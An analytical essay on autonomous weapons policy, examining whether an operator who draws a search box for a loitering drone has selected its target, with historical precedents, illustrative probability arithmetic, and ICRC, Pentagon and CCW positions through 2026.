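Soldiers have fired at things they could not see since the time of catapults. Artillery crews may shell a crossroads through the night to stop the enemy from using it, a practice called interdiction fire. The United States suggests that a weapon able to attack only enemy forces entering an area could be more discriminate than such shelling. This is a good reason to compare a drone with what the army would otherwise do. If the gunner has made a human decision, it seems unreasonable to deny that the operator of a more discriminate weapon has too.

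But in Moyes's terms, the gunner applies force to a "where and when" and the drone to a "what". Nobody would say the gunner had selected a lorry that happened to be passing. (Whether an army may lawfully treat a stretch of land as a target is a separate question.) Artillery shows that people can decide to use force without knowing what it will hit, but not that they have selected what it hits.

Homing torpedoes fit the argument better. Germany's Wren torpedo, from the Second World War, ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two hydrophones that steered it towards the noise of a ship's propeller. Scharre and Horowitz still credit the submarine's crew with choosing the target, because the crew found a ship first and fired at it. Firing into the open ocean in the hope of hitting a ship would have wasted a torpedo. The seeker corrected the crew's aim at a ship they had already picked out.

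This reasoning also applies to groups of targets. The American CBU-105 bomb glides to a cluster of vehicles and releases 40 small warheads, each of which uses laser and infrared sensors to find a vehicle for itself. Work still counts the bomb as semi-autonomous because a person selected the group, and he points out that supervising every warhead would take 40 operators for an attack that lasts seconds. So an operator can select targets without deciding which one each warhead hits.

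This is the best precedent for the search box, but the bomb covers a much smaller area. Work gives its optimal coverage as 1,500 by 500 feet, or about 0.07 km². The 6 km² box is about 86 times as large and stays open for half an hour. According to Scharre and Horowitz, the bomb is useless unless the crew knows exactly which group of vehicles it is attacking, because the warheads cannot loiter or search several kilometres of ground. A drone that can search a wide area does not have this limitation, so its operator can launch it without knowing of any target.

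### The Tomahawk and the Harpy

The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which the US Navy fielded in the early 1980s and never used in combat, falls between a homing torpedo and a weapon that searches for unknown targets. According to Work, a crew fired it at an enemy ship along a known bearing and at an estimated range. If the missile did not detect a ship when it arrived, it began a radar search pattern covering the area the ship could have reached at top speed since launch.

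This is the reported-target case at sea. The crew had a particular ship in mind and drew the search area around what they knew about it. Yet Work, like Scharre and Horowitz, puts the missile among the weapons that select their own targets. Scharre and Horowitz class it as a loitering munition, a kind of weapon that crews launch "without a particular target, or particular target location, in mind", which doesn't fit Work's account of how crews fired it. Their own test is whether a person decided to attack this specific target, and by that test the missile could count as human-targeted when it hit the intended ship. Saying that the missile selected its own target makes more sense given that, once it began searching, the crew could no longer ensure that it would attack that ship rather than another that its radar accepted.

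The Harpy is a harder case for the argument. Scharre and Horowitz compare it with HARM, an American missile that also attacks radars. HARM has a range of 90 km and flies at more than 1,200 km/h, so it is in the air for about four and a half minutes, and its crew has to fire it at a specific radar for it to be useful. The Harpy has a range of 500 km and a top speed of 185 km/h, so it can fly for at least 2.7 hours. Its seeker need not be any more sophisticated than HARM's, but it stays in the air long enough that its crew can launch it without a specific target and let it search for a radar.

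The Harpy meets the argument's conditions. Its crew chooses the area, its endurance limits the time, and its library of radar signals specifies the kind of target. If these limits were enough to select a target, the crew would have selected whichever radar the Harpy destroyed. But Scharre and Horowitz conclude that the Harpy selects its own targets, because the people who launch it know only the class of target and the broad area. Tan, writing in Just Security, calls the Harpy arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

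A defender could reply that these writers have assumed the answer, since their definitions already require a person to decide on specific targets. But their view also has support that doesn't depend on definitions. Suppose the Harpy finds radar A and destroys it. If radar B had been there instead, the crew would have drawn the same area, loaded the same library and launched at the same moment, and the Harpy would have destroyed B. None of the crew's decisions favoured A over B. By contrast, a submarine crew would have had to aim somewhere else to sink a different ship.

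A weapon's designers can still make it safe through its settings, even when nobody selects the target. CAPTOR, an American deep-water mine that entered service in 1979, listened for hostile submarines and released a torpedo when it detected one. Work considers the risk of a mistaken attack to have been extremely low because there were no civilian objects at that depth, the mine ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. He still describes the mine as detecting, classifying and attacking its own target.

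### "The tank" or "a tank"

The diner's order works because the kitchen has only one soup of the day. Similarly, an operator who draws a box to find a reported tank has picked out one vehicle by describing it, much as the submarine's crew picked out a ship by aiming, if that tank is the only thing in the box that matches the profile. If other things in the box match too, the operator has picked out only a kind of vehicle.

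Some illustrative arithmetic shows how quickly "the" becomes "a". The densities here are invented, not measurements from any battlefield. Suppose that other vehicles the software would accept lie at random across the landscape, with an average of *d* per square kilometre. A box with an area of *A* square kilometres then contains *dA* of them on average. To find the chance that it contains none, divide the box into a great many tiny squares, each of which is very probably empty. Multiplying together the chances that each square is empty gives

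e^(−dA),

where e is about 2.718.

| Area searched | Chance of no other match, d = 0.05 per km² | Chance of no other match, d = 0.5 per km² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.07 km² (the CBU-105's coverage) | over 99% | 97% |
| 1 km² | 95% | 61% |
| 6 km² (the example box) | 74% | 5% |
| 79 km² | 2% | practically zero |

The last row is the area in which the reported tank might be. If the tank can average up to 15 km/h, which is slower than the 20 km/h assumed earlier, it could have travelled 5 km in the 20 minutes since the scout saw it. It could be anywhere within a 5 km radius, an area of about 79 km². A box covering that circle is sure to contain the tank at launch, but even at the lower density there is only a 2% chance that it contains no other match.

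The smaller box, by contrast, could easily miss the tank. If the tank were equally likely to be anywhere in the circle, a 6 km² box inside the circle would have only about an 8% chance of containing it. The operator may know that the tank was parked under camouflage netting, which would make the chance higher. But then the operator is relying on what the scout saw the tank doing, and the box itself adds little.

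A defender might object that the drone could hit the reported tank even if other matching vehicles are nearby. Suppose the tank is in the box and the drone attacks one of the matching vehicles at random. In the 6 km² box, it would hit the right tank about 86% of the time at the lower density and 32% at the higher density. In the 79 km² circle, it would hit the right tank 25% of the time even at the lower density. So a small box in an area with few matching vehicles gives the operator fairly good odds, even without certainty that the tank is alone.

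However, the table describes a single moment, and the box stays open for half an hour. A vehicle driving at 15 km/h covers 7.5 km in that time. If all the other vehicles were driving at that speed in straight lines and random directions, the number that were in the 6 km² box at some point would equal the number in a 30 km² area at one moment. At the lower density, the chance of no other match would drop from 74% to about 22%. If only one vehicle in ten were moving, the chance would be about 66%. Shortening the time window can therefore help as much as shrinking the box.

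The formula also gives a rough limit on how old a report can be. Suppose an operator wants the search area to cover everywhere the tank could have gone and to have a 95% chance of containing no other match. At the lower density, the area can be about 1 km², which a tank moving at 15 km/h could leave in a little over two minutes. At the higher density, the operator has about 43 seconds. Both limits run from the scout's last look to the drone's arrival, so they include the flight.

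Real vehicles bunch on roads and in woods rather than scattering at random, and tanks usually move with other tanks, so a report of one makes others nearby more likely. The software may also accept wrecks, decoys and friendly vehicles, all of which count towards *d*. Together, these complications probably make the figures for a reported tank too generous.

A search box is much more likely to single out one target when targets of that kind are rare. LOCAAS, an American weapon that the Pentagon tested but never fielded, could search a box of 62 square miles, or about 160 km². Scharre and Horowitz describe its targets as tanks, while Work writes that its developers wanted to find mobile missile launchers. If there were 0.05 other tanks per square kilometre, the box would contain eight of them on average. But if there were only one other launcher per 1,000 km², there would be about an 85% chance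 that the box contained no second launcher. According to Work, Pentagon leaders dropped LOCAAS because they feared unintended attacks, especially as the search area or duration grew.

The same reasoning applies to the Tomahawk. A warship that can make 30 knots could be anywhere in about 2,400 km² after half an hour. The crew could be 95% sure that no other ship in that area would match only if matching ships were rarer than about one per 47,000 km². That might be realistic in the middle of an ocean, but not near a busy port.

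### Which launches the argument covers

An operator who sees the tank and marks it on live video has selected it, with or without a search box. The argument's conclusion is right in this case, but the argument isn't needed to reach it.

The argument works for a reported tank when the report is fresh, the box covers everywhere the tank could have gone, and the operator has good reason to think that nothing else there will match. A second drone that has just searched the area could provide that reason, because the formula measures the risk from vehicles nobody has checked for. The example launch, with a 20-minute-old report and a 6 km² box, does not meet these conditions.

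The argument does not cover an unknown target. At the lower density, a 6 km² box with no reported tank would contain no match 74% of the time, exactly one 22% of the time and more than one 4% of the time. So if the drone finds a match, it is probably the only one in the box. "The tank in the box" would then have been a correct description, but only by luck, because the operator could not have known at launch that the box contained a tank.

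The valley case is different, although the operator there hadn't seen any of the vehicles either. The intercepts and the reconnaissance flight had identified a particular armoured company, and there was good reason to think no other vehicle in the valley would match. Whichever vehicle the drone hit would almost certainly belong to that company, just as any vehicle hit by the CBU-105's warheads would almost certainly belong to the targeted cluster. The operator can therefore fairly claim to have selected the company as the target. Without the intelligence, an operator who drew the same box on the same valley would be in the same position as a Harpy crew.

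## The case that the machine selects and the box only limits it

The ICRC would not say that the Harpy's crew selected the radar, and it takes the same view of a soldier who draws a search box, because the soldier's decision only starts the search. The drone attacks when its sensor readings match a target profile, perhaps half an hour later. By contrast, a pilot who flies a drone into a tank sets off the attack by deciding to hit that tank. The ICRC (2021) describes autonomous weapons as ones that "fire themselves". The user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike.

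On this view, drawing a box only rules things out, which amounts to choosing only if a single candidate is left. An employer who advertises for a qualified nurse living within ten miles has ruled out almost everyone in the country but hasn't hired anybody. Similarly, the operator has ruled out every house, every lorry and every tank beyond the boundary, but hasn't picked any of the tanks inside it. The ICRC suggests distinguishing autonomous weapons from others by asking whether a person chooses the specific target.

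A drone that loses its communications link to jamming is not necessarily autonomous. Another article in Just Security describes uncrewed vehicles that have no communications link and attack only fixed targets that a person picked beforehand. They work much like cruise missiles, and the author classes them as semi-autonomous. If commanders let the same vehicles hunt for targets of opportunity, the machines select the targets.

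### The three launches

An operator who sees a tank on live video and marks it has chosen the target, and the ICRC does not count the drone as autonomous merely because it locks on and flies the last stretch. But the ICRC also warns that a software upgrade or a change of doctrine may be enough to make a remote-controlled weapon autonomous. If the marked tank disappears behind a wood and the software is allowed to attack the next armoured vehicle instead, no person has chosen that second target.

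Clicking to approve a target may not count as selecting it either. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) argue that a weapon that proposes targets for a person to approve could really be an autonomous one "masquerading" as remote-controlled if the person merely rubber-stamps the machine's calculation. So the operator has to think about whether to attack a particular tank, not just press the button when the software outlines it.

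The unknown target is the clearest case for the ICRC. Nobody has picked a vehicle, so the software settles which one the drone hits.

When a scout has reported a tank, the operator has that tank in mind, but the drone will dive on anything that matches "armoured vehicle". The ICRC's reasoning implies that the machine selects here too, even if the drone hits the tank the scout saw. That seems right for a 6 km² box and a 20-minute-old report, because the operator's intention doesn't steer the drone towards that tank rather than another.

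The walled yard with three parked tanks is a harder case for the ICRC. The ICRC argues that sensors and a generalised profile trigger the strike, and that the user therefore does not choose or know the specific target. The second claim usually follows from the first, but not in the yard. A profile still triggers the strike there, but the operator knows exactly which tanks are present and wants to hit them. The drone counts as autonomous if the test is what triggers the strike, but seems not to if the test is whether a person chose the targets.

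The ICRC's December 2025 paper is slightly more careful in one passage, which says that users do not choose the target and "likely will not know" it. This wording allows that a user might know the target, but not that a user might choose it. The ICRC could reply that the drone would just as readily have hit a fourth tank that drove into the yard. That describes the drone well, but it is a strained description of the operator, who picked those three tanks and had good grounds to expect that the drone would hit one of them.

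There is a similar disagreement about the CBU-105 bomb. Work counts it as semi-autonomous because a person selected the cluster of vehicles, but the ICRC lists sensor-fused munitions, which include the CBU-105, among existing autonomous weapons. The two views differ most when a person picks a group and the weapon picks out the individual members.

### Why the box still matters

Even if the box doesn't select the target, the ICRC cares about its size because it affects how well a person can foresee what the drone will do. In a working paper for the CCW talks, the ICRC (2019) argued that uncertainty about the target, time and place grows as a weapon gets more freedom of action in time and space.

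The 2021 position explains how limits help. An operator who knows a small area well can anticipate what might trigger a strike there and be reasonably certain, at launch, that the attack will be lawful. A short time window leaves less time for that knowledge to go out of date. Both limits also make it easier for someone to watch the weapon and step in. (The ICRC's legal argument is that commanders must assess every possible strike in advance, which is only practicable if there aren't too many possibilities.)

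One of the ICRC's examples is a civilian bus that triggers a weapon whose profile is for personnel carriers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one such bus drives through the box every two hours on average, at random times. The chance that at least one comes through in a window of *t* hours is

1 − e^(−t/2).

That is about 22% for half an hour and 95% for six hours. The operator could draw the same box and use the same profile both times, but a mistake is much more likely in the longer window.

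The number of strikes matters for a similar reason. A drone that blows itself up can hit only one wrong target, but if a crew sends 20 drones into the same box, they could hit 20 wrong targets before anyone notices that the first one hit a bus. A limit on scale would presumably have to count strikes across the whole launch, not for each drone separately.

Boulanin and colleagues argue that the user must be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects and must also exercise judgment and intent over the use of force in the specific attack. A search box helps more with the first requirement than with the second. In a valley with enemy armour and no civilians, an operator can be nearly certain that the drone will hit a lawful target, but nobody will consider the particular vehicle before the drone hits it. A pilot can also hold back from a lawful attack, and the ICRC regards that possibility of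 restraint as part of what autonomous weapons take away.

### The proposed bans and limits

The ICRC wants states to adopt a binding treaty with two bans and limits on all autonomous weapons the bans do not cover. The table applies the December 2025 version of the proposal to the drone that spends half an hour searching 6 km² for armoured vehicles.

| What the ICRC proposes | The example drone |
| --- | --- |
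| Ban weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain | Unclear, because the drone recognises targets with a neural network |
| Ban weapons that target people directly | The ban does not apply, since the target class is vehicles |
| Allow only targets that are military by nature | Complies, if the profile reliably picks out tanks and armoured personnel carriers |
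| Limit duration, area and number of strikes | Half an hour, 6 km² and one strike, with no official figure to compare them with |
| Allow use only where civilians and civilian objects are absent | Depends on where the operator draws the box |
| Require supervision and the ability to step in and deactivate, as far as feasible | Fails once jamming cuts the link, unless supervision is not feasible and the drone can destroy or disable itself |

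An object is military by nature if its character makes it military, whoever is using it. The ICRC counts tanks, warships and military radars as such objects. A lorry that soldiers have borrowed is a military target only while they use it, and fleeing civilians may be driving lorries of the same shape. An operator who picked "lorry" from the menu would therefore break the limit to objects that are military by nature, however small the search box was.

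The first ban could matter more to camera drones than any limit on the box. The ICRC worries most about software that keeps learning after launch and so changes how it picks targets. A drone with a fixed neural network does not do that, and its developers can measure its error rate on test images. But the recommendations at the end of the December 2025 paper give weapons "which incorporate machine learning" as examples of those likely to be unpredictable, without limiting this to software that keeps learning. Read literally, this would cast doubt on nearly every drone that recognises vehicles by their appearance, and the size of the search box would hardly matter. The narrower reading fits the rest of the paper better, but the ICRC should say which it means.

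### A search box for people

If the operator keeps the same box and time window but changes the target class from "armoured vehicle" to "person", the ICRC would ban the launch whatever the size of the box.

Shrinking the box reduces the number of people in it, but anyone left inside may be trying to surrender. The ICRC compares a soldier who lays down a weapon and raises both hands with one who is about to shoulder a weapon and fire. The two movements could look alike to a sensor. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since some governments treat it as a sign of surrender and others as a request to talk. A person can also go from lawful target to protected person within seconds, so even a five-minute window leaves ample time for that to happen.

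Removing all civilians from the area would not solve the problem either, because the law also protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. In *Targeting people*, a policy note for Article 36, Brehm (2019) stresses that an attacker must be able to suspend or cancel an attack to prevent disproportionate civilian harm. An operator cannot do that with a drone that has lost its link.

A drone that destroys a tank will probably kill its crew, so it may seem arbitrary to ban launches against people but only restrict launches against tanks. The ICRC accepts that its ethical concerns extend to any autonomous weapon that endangers people, but considers them most acute when the weapon targets people directly. It also draws the line there for a practical reason, which is that a tank is still a military objective if its crew surrenders, whereas a soldier who surrenders is no longer a lawful target.

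That reason is persuasive about how often a profile would go wrong, but less so about the moral objection to letting a sensor reading trigger a death. Boulanin and colleagues acknowledge that a strict version of that objection would require a person to reason about every use of force. It would rule out autonomous weapons wherever they endanger people, perhaps allowing them only against targets such as incoming missiles, and the ICRC has not taken that position.

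In May 2021 the ICRC knew of no autonomous weapons in use against people, apart from anti-personnel mines. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, published the following week, cited a UN panel's report on fighting in Libya in March 2020. The panel wrote that drones had hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops, and that weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small loitering munition, could attack without a data link, which it called a "fire, forget and find" capability. The passage Article 36 quotes does not establish that a Kargu-2 attacked anyone while searching by itself, because it mentions other armed drones in the same sentence and describes the attacks as remote.

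### How the limits developed

The ICRC's list grew partly out of its work with SIPRI. In June 2019 the two organisations held a workshop in Stockholm, where participants worked through fictional but realistic attacks on land, at sea and in the air. Boulanin and colleagues sorted the possible controls into three groups:

- controls on the weapon, such as its target type, search area, time window and automatic shut-off
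- controls on the surroundings, such as fences, warnings and exclusion zones that keep civilians out
- controls through contact between the person and the weapon, such as live supervision and a way to call off the attack.

A search box is the first kind of control. If one kind is weak, the others have to compensate, so an army that expects jamming would need stricter limits on targets and a reliable automatic shut-off. Still, Boulanin and colleagues thought most foreseeable situations would need all three kinds, so they would rarely accept a box alone.

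The 2020 report left open whether states should turn these controls into law, technical standards or good practice. In 2021 the ICRC favoured binding law. It also asked for a ban on weapons that target people, whereas Boulanin and colleagues had written that such weapons would probably need live human supervision or direct human control in all circumstances.

The ICRC's October 2025 paper set out how existing law applies to autonomous weapons. A second version, dated December 2025, added an executive summary and editorial updates. The two bans and the main kinds of limit are the same as in 2021.

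The wording on supervision did change in a way that matters for a jammed drone. In 2019 the ICRC described supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate as "absolute minimum requirements". A year later, Boulanin and colleagues allowed that attacks on objects might not need supervision in narrow circumstances. The 2021 position called for rules to ensure effective supervision, without stating an exception. The December 2025 paper calls for supervision "to the maximum extent feasible" and accepts a mechanism that destroys or disables the weapon where supervision isn't feasible.

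So a drone that loses its link over the search box fails the 2019 standard but might pass the 2025 one, depending largely on what "feasible" means. An army could argue that nobody can supervise a drone under heavy jamming. The ICRC could answer that a fibre-optic drone would have kept the operator in contact as far as its cable reached.

None of these proposals sets a numerical limit on area or time. The ICRC asks for limits on duration and geographic scope but doesn't say how many minutes or square kilometres. Boulanin and colleagues concluded that there was probably no "one-size-fits-all" combination of controls, which helps explain why. Six square kilometres of open sea may contain only one warship, while the same area of a city could contain tens of thousands of people.

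Treaties can set numerical limits, though. The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if they also meet other conditions, such as having an electronic self-destruct mechanism. But while an inspector can count submunitions in a warehouse, they cannot tell by examining a drone whether its next search box will be too big. A treaty without numerical limits would suit more kinds of terrain, but a government could call almost any box "limited", and it would be hard to prove otherwise.

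### Human Rights Watch, Article 36 and Gubrud

In a review of the Pentagon's 2023 directive, written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, Human Rights Watch asks whether people have "meaningful human control" over the weapon. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that by their nature select and engage targets without such control, and to require such control over all others. Under this test, a machine could select the target while a person still had meaningful control, and a tight search box might be part of that control. Human Rights Watch welcomed the directive's new requirement that a weapon be able to complete its attack within a suitable geographic area.

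Human Rights Watch objected that the Pentagon had removed several references to "control" from its policy and had never explained what "appropriate levels of human judgment" are, or who decides. A Pentagon official told campaigners in January 2023 that the word "control" had raised questions about how it differed from "judgment". Human Rights Watch prefers "control" because it covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm. The difference matters when a drone's link is jammed. The operator may have used excellent judgment in drawing the box, but has no physical way to stop the attack once the link breaks.

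Article 36 focuses more on how states could agree. In 2021 it noted that the French defence ministry's ethics committee, the ICRC and campaigners all considered some systems unacceptable and others in need of regulation, though they used different terms. It hoped that a shared structure of bans and regulations, with broad definitions, would stop states from talking past each other. If a treaty covered every weapon that strikes on a sensor match, negotiators could debate the size of the box without first agreeing on who selects the target. The current CCW draft still depends on who selects the target, because it exempts a weapon when a person determines the specific target or group.

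Mark Gubrud, a physicist who opposes autonomous weapons, criticized the Pentagon's "semi-autonomous" category in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (Gubrud, 2015). He argues that no clear line separates it from full autonomy, so a weapon that identifies and attacks targets by itself can pass as semi-autonomous and avoid the senior review. He has made the same argument about the LRASM, an American anti-ship missile.

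Gubrud was criticising the 2012 directive, and the 2023 version addresses part of his complaint by excluding classes and types of target from "specific target group". But the clause on munitions that lock on after launch still depends on procedures that make it likely the weapon will meet only the selected target. A manufacturer could ask the Pentagon to class search-box drones as semi-autonomous by promising that crews would launch them only on fresh reports, which nobody could check by examining the drone.

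### Weapons that armies already use

If a sensor match makes a weapon autonomous, armed forces have used autonomous weapons for decades with little controversy. For example, the radar-hunting missile that the speaker on ChinaTalk called the status quo finds its target with no human control after launch. Critics can conclude that the ICRC has defined autonomous weapons too broadly or exaggerated the danger.

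The ICRC accepts that many existing weapons fit its definition of an autonomous weapon, including mines, some loitering munitions, the guns that defend ships against missiles, and the systems that protect tanks from rockets. It would limit most of them rather than ban them, and it argues that armed forces already observe similar limits. They mostly use autonomous weapons against objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and a person supervises almost all of them and can intervene. Defense One (2021) likewise describes the use of such weapons as extremely limited, and gives the Phalanx as an example.

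The Phalanx is a weak defence of the search box because it is at most a precedent for autonomous weapons under much tighter conditions. The gun protects one ship, usually with a sailor who can switch it off, and its typical target is a missile with nobody inside. The example drone searches 6 km² of land for crewed vehicles and may have no supervisor.

However, the ICRC's account of existing practice is slightly oversimplified. Boulanin and colleagues write that all existing autonomous weapons operate under direct human supervision, even though they have just observed that nobody can supervise a landmine. The ICRC's claim that "almost all" do is easier to defend, but the exceptions matter because they are the weapons most like the search-box drone. A Harpy can search for hours without supervision, and nobody oversees each of the CBU-105's warheads, though the bomb's attack is small and brief.

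Mines are the precedent that best supports the ICRC's position. Armies had long used them before states restricted them by treaty in 1980 and tightened the rules in 1996. Most states then decided that restrictions weren't enough for anti-personnel mines and agreed to ban them in 1997. A weapon's long use is therefore poor evidence that its risks are acceptable.

The ICRC also argues that autonomous weapons make attacks less precise rather than more, because the user knows less about what the weapon will hit, when and where. This is convincing if the alternative is a piloted drone or a guided missile aimed at one tank, but less so if jamming has grounded the piloted drones and the alternative is to shell a crossroads all night, which might hit more civilians than a drone that attacks only armoured vehicles.

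The ICRC's argument that armed forces already observe the limits it proposes will also weaken if practice changes. In 2025 the ICRC noted a trend towards a wider range of targets and situations, including "offensive" weapons such as loitering munitions. If armies start launching thousands of search-box drones without clearing civilians away or having anyone watch, the argument will no longer hold.

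## The case that "who selects" is the wrong test

The first two views disagree about whether the operator or the drone selects the target, but both assume that one of them does. On the third view, people and software select the target together, so naming one of them as the selector explains little. This view holds that rules should be about how much human judgment went into the use of force, whatever the weapon is called.

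In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari, who treats selection as shared work, asks which tasks people finish before they activate the weapon and which they leave to it. For the drone that searches for armoured vehicles, the list might run like this:

- A government decides that enemy armour is the kind of thing its forces may attack.
- Engineers choose the training pictures and set the match threshold.
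- A staff officer or the operator picks the box, the time window and the target class.
- The operator decides to launch.
- The software finds a vehicle, compares it with the profile and attacks.

Anyone who answers "the operator" or "the drone" has to ignore part of this list.

A person can also select a target with hardly any judgment. The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, recounts the dispute over Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza. According to press reports, Israeli personnel approved its recommendations after 20 seconds' thought. The military rejects the press figures and describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the press reports are right, human approval of every target was a weak safeguard.

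### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The American military already has a rule of this kind. Since 2012, the Pentagon's directive has required weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The rule covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so it applies to a search-box drone whether the operator or the drone selects the target.

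The American government has deliberately left the meaning of "appropriate" open. Its 2018 paper on human-machine interaction argued that the right level of human judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. A ship's crew under missile attack may have seconds to respond, while a crew hunting a tank usually has longer. Some advocates of strict human control accept part of this argument. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, warn against imposing one procedure on every autonomous weapon, since milder control might be enough for some defensive systems.

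New technology is another reason for flexibility. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the 2023 rewrite, said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that his team drafted the directive to be adaptable. Sari adds that a shallow definition could be worse than none, because governments would build their detailed rules on it.

It is hard to tell what the standard forbids. It does not require a person to approve each strike or to stay in contact with the weapon. Even an American army colonel who worked on defences against drones got this wrong in 2021, when he said that Pentagon policy required a person to authorise the engagement at some point. Gregory Allen corrected him a year later in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, pointing out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy.

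The confusion persisted in June 2026, when a Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That is hard to reconcile with a directive that defines autonomous weapons by their ability to act without further intervention and then explains how officials may approve them. The statement could be true if launching the weapon counts as being in the loop. But then the phrase rules out almost nothing, since it also covers an operator who sends a drone into a search box without knowing of any vehicle there.

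### The Senate committee's version

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to fill in some of the detail. Its draft of the annual defence bill keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and, as Arms Control Today reports, adds that weapons must:

- allow human operators to supervise them
- include a way to intervene or terminate
- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
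- give their controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of target selection data and logic.

A drone with a radio kill switch seems to satisfy the first four while its link works. Once jamming cuts the link, nobody can supervise it or take manual control. Whether the drone still complies depends on whether the requirements apply to its design or to each flight, and the phrase "allow for supervision" suggests design. A timer that destroys the drone after half an hour might count as a way to terminate, though no person would decide to stop that particular attack.

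Keeping records is difficult because a drone that blows itself up destroys its own log, and it cannot transmit the log first if it is jammed. The army would still have the software version, profile, threshold and box it loaded before launch. But those settings are identical for the reported tank and the unknown one, so to tell the two launches apart, a reviewer would also need a record of what the operator knew. "Target selection data and logic" may or may not include that.

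The committee would also write the Pentagon's existing senior review into law and set up a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would have a testing office, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds, check that the weapons work in realistic conditions. In the same draft, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so it is not trying to keep them off the battlefield. NOTUS points out that the bill does not specify what human judgment would look like.

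The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it in June, and its final wording could differ from the committee's. Both houses must agree on it and the president must sign it. It lapses if the houses do not pass it before the next Congress begins in January 2027.

### British and NATO wording

The Cove compares the American phrase with its British and NATO counterparts. Britain's policy on military AI calls for "appropriate human oversight", and a wider defence ministry paper aims for "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and for clear human responsibility.

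*The Cove* treats these standards more as closely related than as distinct alternatives, and all of them leave someone to work out what is appropriate. They could still give different results for a jammed drone. An operator can finish exercising judgment before launch. Oversight normally continues during the attack, so an operator who has lost the link no longer oversees it, unless "oversight" also covers supervising the planning. NATO's "care" could require an effort to find out what else is in the box. Its responsibility requirement is easier to meet, since a commander can answer for a strike without having known anything about the vehicle.

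The differences matter in practice because allies often share equipment. According to *The Cove*, Australian commanders on coalition operations follow whichever standard the partner built into the targeting tool.

### What states agreed in Geneva

The expert group that had been negotiating under the CCW adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. The report describes an autonomous weapon as one or more weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by the system's operator. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), also by Sari, quotes the full wording, which also requires that the engagement "results in loss of life".

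So the negotiators kept selection in the definition, along with the exemption for attacks in which people determine a specific target or a "specific group of targets". On the last day, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, the chair explained that a specific group is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a formation they have identified. If they set only a class of targets and the system determines which objects within it to attack, the exemption does not apply.

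This makes it very hard to argue that drawing a box determines a group of targets, though the armoured company in the valley could still qualify. The chair's explanation is not part of the adopted wording, and the definition is a working one with no legal force. But no delegation challenged the explanation when the chair invited comments.

Some delegations had wanted a stricter exemption. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the 31 August session, Bangladesh backed the wording "group of specific targets", so that a person would have to determine each member. Ireland warned that the operator's assessment of the target becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the further it travels. It supported a Brazilian proposal to tie the exemption to the time and circumstances of the attack. The proposal would have mattered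 most for the reported tank, which an operator might properly identify at launch and lose track of minutes later. The chair's explanation mentions neither time nor area.

The negotiators also argued about human judgment. Pakistan had distinguished judgment, such as deciding whether a target is lawful, from control, the ability to act on that decision. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), a report in the South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21, gives setting a weapon's area, duration and target characteristics as an example of control. On that account, drawing the search box is control, and deciding whether it is safe to launch into the box is judgment.

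The June draft called for "human judgement and control". By the last day this had become "control and human judgment", which Portugal, Pakistan and others had opposed because it might allow control without a human. Turkey stated for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control. It added that one of the provisions on human judgment allows autonomous functions within "mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", words a government could easily use to describe a search box.

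According to Hankyoreh 21, the negotiators also removed several clauses that had been in the June draft:

- a ban on using these weapons where nobody can anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as the law requires
- a requirement that the weapons' operation be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable
- a limit on the number of engagements a weapon may carry out by itself
- a rule against substantially changing a weapon's targets or mission limits unless a person makes or approves the change.

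In August the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had listed the first two among the elements that states must keep. Israel argued that the law requires a reasonable assessment based on the available information, not foresight of a weapon's effects, and the United States objected that the first clause duplicated another one. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that the United States and Russia also forced out a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still judged the text a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations.

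Those negotiations did not follow. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the CCW's review conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the last night from the viewpoint of an advocacy group. At about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected, and by half past three the word "negotiate" and the prohibitions had been removed. The CCW works by consensus, so any member can block a binding rule in 2028 as well.

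### When software draws the box

Everyone in the dispute so far has assumed that a person draws the search box. In a CSIS paper, Bondar and Mande ask the Pentagon to include command software in its definition. They expect such software will soon assign targets and determine when to strike without an operator's approval.

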